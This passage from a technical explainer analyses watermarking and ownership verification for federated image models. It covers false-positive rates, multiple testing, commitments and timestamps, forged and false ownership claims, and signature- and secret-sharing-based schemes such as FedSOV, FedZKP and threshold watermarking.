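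### FedOT and tracing by bits

*FedOT* applies the two steps to image generators with a 48-bit string. Sixteen bits are the same for all clients and are used to verify ownership, and the other 32 identify the client.

The chance level is one half per bit, and the threshold is 0.69, so at least 12 of the 16 ownership bits have to match. An unrelated picture reaches that with probability

$$\frac{1820+560+120+16+1}{2^{16}}\approx 3.8\%,$$

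where the terms count the ways to match 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 bits. The server draws the 16 bits at random, so this holds on average whatever string the reader extracts from an unrelated picture. The false-positive rate given in the paper is 0.1%, read from a measured error curve. Applied to all 48 bits, the same threshold would let through 0.28% of random strings, so the measurement may refer to the whole string. To get below 0.1% with 16 bits, the judge would have to require 15.

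A judge can examine many pictures from the same service. The extra pictures help if an innocent generator's pictures give unrelated strings, but they add little if those strings are all similar.

In a test with five clients and 1,000 pictures from each, the server attributed 98.12% of pictures to the right client and 1.88% to the wrong one. If those errors are scattered at random, a majority vote over 11 pictures would be wrong about once in 50 million cases.

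As the number of clients grows, each client's 32-bit string collides with more of the others. *FedOT* gives a collision probability of 0.303% for 100 randomly chosen strings and 0.350% for 100,000. These are evidently rates per pair of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, and 15 collisions among them would give the first figure. The second matches the probability that two random 32-bit strings agree in at least 24 places. At that rate, each of 100,000 clients would collide with about 350 others. Choosing the strings to be far apart removes the collisions for up to 1,000 clients, but with 10,000 the rate is back to 0.337%.

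Colluding clients can hide from tracing without defeating the ownership test. When three clients averaged the parts of their models that carry the bits, 96% of the ownership bits were still correct, because all three models had the same ownership bits. Only 58% to 68% of the tracing bits were correct, compared with 50% expected from a random string.

A single thief could also replace the part of the model that draws the final picture, which carries the whole watermark, with the freely available original. This removed the mark completely and hardly changed picture quality. *FedOT* therefore retrains that part to work with an altered internal code before federated training starts. The rest of the model adapts to the new code, so the original part then produces something like a photographic negative. A thief who notices this can invert the colours, but the recovered pictures scored 25.1 on FID,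 a quality measure on which lower is better. The stolen model scored 20.4, and the free generator, before any federated training, scored 23.0, so the thief would get better pictures from the free generator.

### A thousand tests

A false-positive probability applies to one test, but a federation with separate trigger sets runs many. If it tests 100 clients' sets on 10 suspect models, it runs 1,000 tests. At a false-positive probability of $10^{-3}$ per test, it should expect one false match on average even if none of the ten models was copied from its own. If the tests are statistically independent, the probability of at least one false match is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

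| What the judge tests | Number of tests | Expected false matches at 10⁻³ | Expected false matches at 2⁻⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared trigger set on 10 models | 10 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 100 clients' sets on 1 model | 100 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 clients' sets on 10 models | 1,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| The same, with triggers saved from 50 rounds | 50,000 | 50 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last row matters for a scheme like BlackCATT, whose triggers change during training. The first row shows another advantage of using one shared trigger set to settle ownership. The judge checks individual clients only after a model has passed the shared test, so the number of clients no longer multiplies the risk to outside developers.

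An owner who needs separate sets can divide the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). To keep the risk of any false match in 1,000 tests below $10^{-3}$, each test needs a false-match probability below $10^{-6}$. With 100 triggers and ten classes, that raises the threshold from 21 matching labels to 28. The test will still very rarely miss a copy, even one that keeps only 60% of its trigger labels.

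If the probability of a false match is $2^{-64}$ per test, a federation could run more than $10^{16}$ tests before the expected number of false matches reached 0.001. But that probability assumes that the chance level is right and the answers are independent. In the limiting case described earlier for patterned noise, an innocent model passes the 47% threshold with probability 0.0016, so a thousand such tests would produce 1.6 false matches on average, not the $5\times10^{-17}$ expected under those assumptions.

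Trigger sets with a single label each can give even worse results. In the failed experiment with small patterns, 100 clients shared ten labels. An innocent model that put all the triggers in one class would match ten clients' sets perfectly, so ten such models would produce 100 false matches at any threshold.

A judge who finds one match in a long search can repeat the test on triggers the owner has held back. A model that had a $10^{-3}$ chance of passing by luck would pass again only one time in a thousand, but a model that puts all the triggers in one class would pass every time, because the new triggers have the same label as the first ones.

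## From a passed test to a claim of ownership

Passing a repeat test on fresh triggers makes luck a poor explanation for a match. The owner, though, wants a ruling on where the suspect model came from and whose it is, and that takes a longer argument:

1. The claimant fixed the triggers and their labels before the suspect model existed.
2. The suspect model gives the assigned labels more often than an independent model would.
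3. Only derivation from the protected model explains this.
4. The claimant is entitled to the protected model.

The first three premises imply that the suspect is a derived model, and the fourth gives the claimant a right to complain about it. The binomial formula is relevant only to the second premise.

### Fixing the triggers before the suspect model exists

Anyone can produce a list of inputs and labels that a given model matches perfectly, by querying the model and writing down its answers. Szyller and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which someone with two models finds inputs on which they disagree and presents one model's answers as its watermark. They conclude that a passed test is not enough to declare ownership unless the procedure keeps accidental matches random. The claimant therefore has to be able to prove that they chose the triggers before querying the model.

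The usual proof is a commitment. The owner feeds the secret and a fresh random string into a cryptographic function and publishes the short result. Later, the owner reveals both inputs, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare. The scheme is *hiding* if the published value reveals nothing about the secret, and *binding* if the owner can't find a different secret that matches the value. The random string protects secrets that are easy to guess. A label in a ten-class task has only ten possible values, so without the string a thief could try all ten and see which result matches.

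In the proof by Adi and colleagues, the commitment scheme's binding property stops a dishonest claimant from swapping the triggers after seeing a model, and its hiding property stops a thief from learning the triggers from the published key.

A commitment fixes the content but not the date, so it needs a timestamp as well. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and found that most don't mention timestamps, partly because timestamping requires another party whom everyone trusts, and that some don't mention commitments at all. Their commitment also includes the claimant's identity, which ties the triggers to a person or company.

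DAWN treats the model whose digest was published first as the original. The accused can therefore rebut the verdict by giving the judge a model whose digest was published before the owner's, but a model with no published digest does not count. The judge has to check that the submitted model answers every trigger as the suspect service does.

These rules suit a finished model, but a federation sends out a new model in every round. Suppose a client copies the global model in round 90 of 100 and publishes the copy's digest right away, while the owner publishes a digest only after the last round. Under the rules, the client's copy would count as the original. The owner can prevent this by publishing a digest of each round's model, linked to the trigger set, before sending the model to any client. Each digest takes about 32 bytes, so 250 rounds would need only about 8 kilobytes.

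A bigger problem is that the accused may never have published anything. Liu and colleagues say they know of no existing model with a timestamp. Against a model without one, a dishonest claimant can query the service, build triggers that fit the model, and commit to them the same day. DAWN's rules allow a claim against an unpublished model no matter how old the model is. An innocent operator could still use records such as dated release notes or invoices to show when the service started, and a judge could require the claimant's commitment to be older than the service.

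### Selecting which matches to show

After confirming the dates, the judge compares the score with what an independent model would get. Even honest triggers can make this comparison misleading if an independent model gives many of them the same answer. A dishonest claimant can also distort it by choosing what to show the judge.

Adi and colleagues commit to every trigger separately, so an owner can open some commitments and save the rest for later cases. Suppose a claimant commits to 1,000 noise images with random labels. An independent ten-class model will match about 100 of them by chance. The claimant queries the service in private, finds the matches, and opens only those in front of the judge, for a score of 100%. Testing the claimant's own model won't reveal this, because the claimant can train it on all 1,000 images. If the judge chooses which commitments to open, the score falls to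 about 10%.

A claimant can do the same with whole trigger sets. DAWN lets an owner register several versions of a watermark and win with any one of them. At a false-positive probability of $10^{-3}$ per set, a claimant with 1,000 unrelated sets has the same 63% chance of a false match as a federation that runs 1,000 tests. The judge can again divide the acceptable risk by the number of sets, but this fails if the claimant can register under several names. With a limit of $2^{-64}$ per set, no practical number of sets would give the claimant a realistic chance of a false match, as long as the chance calculation is right.

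### False claims with carefully made triggers

A claimant who meets every date requirement and opens every commitment can still win an ownership claim against an innocent developer. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with triggers that unrelated models also match.

Their method relies on transfer, in which images altered to fool one network also fool others. The dishonest claimant makes triggers by altering images to fool the claimant's own model and a few others trained for the purpose, instead of drawing triggers at random. The claimant then commits to these images and gets a timestamp. Models that other people train later tend to make the same mistakes, so all of the judge's checks succeed. The claimant doesn't need to see the victim's model, which may not exist yet.

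Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 triggers on image classifiers that were not federated. The table shows the hardest setting for the claimant, in which the suspect model has a different architecture and training data. It covers two of the six schemes they attacked and gives the thresholds a judge would set from reference models, using either the average or the lowest score of an extracted model.

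| Suspect model | Scheme | Score of the innocent model | Threshold, average rule | Threshold, lowest-extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Adi and colleagues | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| | DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | Adi and colleagues | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| | DAWN | 87.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition (faces) | Adi and colleagues | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
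| | DAWN | 68.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial image-analysis service, and the researchers knew nothing about its architecture or training data. Under the average rule, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three targets. Liu and colleagues report that only one scheme, which isn't in the table, resisted under the lowest-extracted rule. But by their figures, DAWN also resisted in the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, where the innocent model scored 69.3% and the false claim needed 76% to succeed.

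A threshold from the binomial formula does no better on the ten-class models. All four scores are above WAFFLE's 47%, so a judge would announce a match with a confidence of $1-2^{-64}$ against a model that nobody copied. The Amazon result is weaker than it looks because the face task has only two labels. The $2^{-64}$ standard therefore requires 93 matches out of 100, and 68 would fail. Random guessing gives 68 or more matches about once in 5,000 attempts.

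The claimant doesn't need an accurate model either. On CIFAR-10, a claimant whose model was 75% accurate could exceed the average-rule thresholds of all six schemes against a suspect model that was 86.3% accurate. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the other models.

The main obstacle to a false claim is data, because Liu and colleagues assume that the claimant has data like the suspect's. They note that this may protect models trained on rare or private datasets. Many federated models are trained on such datasets, but the requirement protects them only against outsiders. A client of the federation has suitable data by definition, and could use them to make false claims against competitors in the same field.

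### Defences against false claims

The judge could demand proof that the claimant followed the published procedure. Cryptographers can prove that a program ran correctly, but Liu and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't cover how the claimant chose the triggers beforehand. A claimant could still choose bad triggers and run the rest of the procedure honestly.

It is more effective for the judge to train several independent models and score them on the claimant's triggers. If they all pass the threshold test, the triggers are worthless as evidence. A claimant could use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave and then design triggers on which those models fail the test, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

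Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers. This suits WAFFLE, whose noise images require no task data. But every owner would then have to involve a judge before training, even though few models ever lead to a dispute.

In a less demanding variant, the owner commits to a secret key, and a public program generates the images and labels from it, as in the scheme for hyperdimensional classifiers. The claimant could then cheat only by trying many keys. If the program draws a separate random label for each image, each key passes with probability $2^{-64}$, so the search is infeasible. With WAFFLE's ten patterns, it might take only about 600 keys, because a model that gives all images of a pattern the same label passes with probability 0.0016. A key found this way would work against other people's models only if they label noise as the claimant's test model does, which nobody seems to have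 measured.

Innocent developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, it cut the score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is below 47% but still above the 29% that the average rule gives for the scheme of Adi and colleagues. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It seems unfair to ask this of innocent developers, and a claimant could respond with larger alterations, although a judge might notice those.

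### Innocent reasons for a real match

Even with honest triggers, a high score can have causes other than theft.

A suspect model may pass the test because it shares an ancestor with the model it is accused of copying. Suppose a group of hospitals watermarks version 1 of its model and releases it for research, then privately trains version 2 from version 1. If a company builds on version 1, as the release allows, and the hospitals accuse it of stealing version 2, the company's model may match nearly all the triggers. Using new triggers for each version would prevent this false match, provided that the old version doesn't match them.

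The triggers may have leaked, since every test reveals some of them to the service's operator. A thief can use leaked triggers to remove a watermark, but a model trained on them can also acquire the watermark. An innocent developer may train on them if the images and their labels end up in a public collection, where a rival could deliberately place them.

Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several trigger sets and revealing a different one in each public test, although a model can hold only a limited number. They also sketch a zero-knowledge protocol that would let the owner prove a match without revealing the triggers to the verifier. If the suspect model is behind an API, querying it still reveals the triggers to its operator.

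In federated learning, a model can also pass the test because a client joined two federations. If a FedIPR client uses the same triggers in both, it will mark both models, and each will pass the test for that client even though neither federation copied the other's model.

Finally, the operator may have a licence. Every client received the model legitimately, and a client's agreement may allow it to offer the model as a service or pass it on to a subsidiary. The judge would then be correct to find that the suspect model derives from the protected one, but nobody would have done anything wrong. Testing more triggers cannot show whether the use was licensed, because that depends on the contract.

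### Added and forged watermarks

A thief can respond to an ownership claim with a counterclaim, and Lee and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In ownership piracy, the thief trains the stolen copy on a second trigger set. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the copy unchanged and searches for altered images to which the copy already gives the desired answers. Either way, both the owner and the thief pass the test on the same model.

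Liu and colleagues consider the problem of forged watermarks solved when owners use timestamps. A thief must have the model before forging a watermark for it, so an owner who committed to the model before releasing it has the earlier date.

Without timestamps, the judge can test each side's triggers on the other side's model. The owner's triggers should work on both models, whereas triggers that the thief added later should work only on the thief's copy. This test exposes piracy but not an ambiguity attack, in which the thief makes images that fool the stolen network, because those images probably fool the owner's nearly identical network too.

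Lee and colleagues propose that the judge ask both sides for a working model without any watermark. Only the owner has one, from before the watermark was added, because the thief stole the model afterwards. A thief who could remove the owner's watermark would have used the resulting model for the service and avoided the dispute.

The proposal suits an owner who trains a model first and watermarks it later, but many federated owners never have an unmarked version of their model. WAFFLE embeds the triggers before the first round, and in FedIPR the clients train on them throughout. A server that follows Merkle-Sign does keep an unmarked original, but the other owners would have to rely on dates or train a second model.

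### Which party may claim the model

Suppose a company hires a firm to run the server and trains a model with 20 clients. The server can add triggers after each averaging step, as in WAFFLE. The company can join as the initiator and add its own triggers through its updates. Each client can also add its own trigger set, as in FedIPR. If watermarks from all three methods can coexist in one model, which the papers don't test, 22 parties could pass the threshold test on it.

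None of these matches would be a false positive. Each shows that the claimant could influence the training, but a firm hired to run the server can do that without owning the model. A client that leaked the model could also pass the test and then claim to be an owner.

The papers disagree about who owns the model. Tekgul and colleagues treat the company that commissioned the training as the owner. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedSOV*, argue that the clients, not the server, own the model, because the server contributes no private data and too few other resources. The parties can settle this with an agreement signed before training, but not with an experiment. Some newer schemes can at least link a claim to a list of members.

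#### Signatures from a list of clients

FedSOV uses a white-box watermark, so the judge needs the suspect model's weights. Such watermarks are easy to forge if the string of bits is the only proof, because anyone who has the weights can choose a matrix of multipliers afterwards that gives whatever string they like. For example, if a model had only the weights 2 and −1, the multipliers (1, 1) would give 1, which is positive and reads as the bit 1, while (−1, −1) would give −1, which is negative and reads as the bit 0.

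FedSOV therefore publishes the matrix in advance and makes the string depend on digital signatures.

1. Each client generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the server.
2. The server joins all the public keys together and hashes them into a string of fixed length, for example 2,048 bits.
3. The clients train this string into the model's weights.
4. In a dispute, the judge reads the string from the suspect model and compares it with the hash of the public keys. The judge then sends the claimant a random message, and the claimant signs it with the private key.

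An eavesdropper can't reuse the signature, because it is valid only for that message. The string also stays the same length however many clients there are. In the paper's comparison, as the number of clients grew, FedIPR with 100 bits per client fell towards 50% of bits correct, no better than guessing, while FedSOV stayed above 99%. The judge can accept a 2,048-bit string with up to about 18% of its bits wrong and still keep an attacker's chance of forging a valid one below $2^{-128}$.

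A valid signature shows that the claimant is on the list of clients, which a trigger-set match can't show. But the server assembles the list of public keys, and FedSOV assumes that it does so correctly. A dishonest server could add a key of its own unless the clients check the list before training starts.

#### Proof without revealing the secret

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedZKP*, want the judge to learn nothing that could help a thief. Each client chooses a secret string of bits $s$ and publishes a puzzle

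$$y = A\,s \oplus e,$$

where $A$ is a random table of zeros and ones, $e$ is a secret string with a fixed number of ones, and $\oplus$ adds bits so that 1 + 1 = 0. If $e$ were zero, anyone could solve for $s$ by school algebra. With a suitable amount of noise, cryptographers believe that the work grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The server hashes all the clients' puzzles into one string, and the clients embed it in the weights.

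To claim the model, a client proves that it knows the solution to its puzzle without revealing it. The client sends a commitment, the judge replies with a random challenge, and the client answers. Someone who doesn't know the solution can't answer every possible challenge, so their chance of passing falls with each repetition. Even if the judge leaks the whole conversation, nobody learns anything useful from it.

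FedZKP also needs the weights, and it allows only clients to claim ownership. Like FedSOV, it proves that a claimant belongs to the group but does not specify whether one client may act without the others.

#### A minimum number of cooperating clients

*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) requires several clients to run the test together. "Threshold" in the title means the smallest number of clients, $t$ out of $K$, who can run the test, not the share of triggers that a suspect model must match. In the paper's example, five hospitals set $t = 3$, so no single hospital can claim the model or remove the watermark.

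The method uses Shamir's secret sharing. For $t = 2$, the secret is the value of a straight line at 0. If the secret is 5 and the line is $5 + 2x$, clients 1, 2 and 3 receive 7, 9 and 11. Any two clients can recover the line and therefore the secret, which clients 1 and 2 compute as 2 × 7 − 9 = 5. A single value fits every possible secret, so one client alone learns nothing about the secret. For $t = 3$, a parabola replaces the line.

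In the real scheme, the secret is a random list with one number for each model parameter, and the clients' combined updates push the weights slightly in that direction. To test a suspect model, each cooperating client computes the dot product of the model's weights and its own share of the secret. The group combines the resulting numbers by the same kind of arithmetic, so nobody has to reconstruct the secret. The result measures how closely the suspect's weights align with the secret direction.

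The test therefore has a second threshold. A suspect model counts as marked if its alignment is at least four standard deviations above the average for unrelated models, which gives a false-positive rate of about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

In simulations on small image datasets, the watermark stayed above this level with up to 128 clients, while separate watermarks for each client fell below it with 16 or more clients. With 32 clients, accuracy dropped by at most 0.31 percentage points at the recommended strength. The watermark survived pruning of 90% of the weights, and fine-tuning with up to 20% of the training data could not remove it without a substantial loss of accuracy. Training a new network on the model's answers removed it. The experiments used IID data, and the design assumes that clients follow the protocol during training.

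The choice of $t$ depends partly on how much the hospitals trust one another. If all five hospitals must cooperate, a hospital that leaked the model can block the test by refusing. If any two are enough, two dishonest hospitals can recover the secret and try to remove the watermark.

### The probability that a matching model is a copy

A judge who has worked through these objections still has to decide how likely it is that the suspect is a derived model. That probability depends on how common copies are among the models the owner tests, as well as on the false-positive rate.

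Suppose that one in 1,000 tested services runs a derived model, that the test detects 90% of derived models, and that an independent model passes with probability $10^{-3}$. Among a million services, 1,000 run derived models, and 900 of these pass. The other 999,000 are independent, and about 999 of them pass too. So 900 of 1,899 matches are real, or about 47%. Bayes' rule gives the same result, with $D$ for "derived" and $M$ for "match":

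$$P(D\mid M)=\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.001\times 0.999}\approx 0.47 .$$

A test that wrongly flags only one innocent model in a thousand can therefore be wrong about more than half of the models it flags. Other evidence can make a match much more convincing. If the operator is a former client who left after a quarrel, the judge might put the probability at 10% before the test, and a match would raise it to 99%.

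With a false-positive probability of $2^{-64}$, the one-in-1,000 case looks settled, because the odds in favour of derivation come to about 17 million billion to one. But that holds only if every assumption behind $2^{-64}$ is true. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that one of them fails in a particular case, for example because the triggers leaked or the claimant is dishonest, and let $q$ be the probability that an innocent model then passes. The overall false-positive probability is

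$$(1-\varepsilon)\,2^{-64}+\varepsilon q .$$

The second term dominates for any realistic $\varepsilon$. The values in the next table are illustrative and use the same one-in-1,000 starting point and 90% detection rate.

| Probability that an assumption fails, $\varepsilon$ | Probability that an innocent model then passes, $q$ | Overall false-positive probability | Probability that a match is a copy |
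|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | almost exactly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10⁻³ | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.005 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 0.01 | 8% |

If there is a 1% chance that an assumption fails, and a 10% chance that an innocent model then passes, the $2^{-64}$ test is no better than the test at $10^{-3}$. The last row roughly describes a dishonest claimant who uses transferable triggers against a ten-class model.

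Doubling the number of triggers reduces only the $2^{-64}$ term, so it leaves the last four rows unchanged. Checking the triggers on independent models reduces the other term. In the fourth row, if an assumption does not hold, each independent model passes the test with probability one half. Five such models would then all fail the test only about 3% of the time. If the judge tests five and all fail, the probability that a match is a copy rises from 15% to about 85%.
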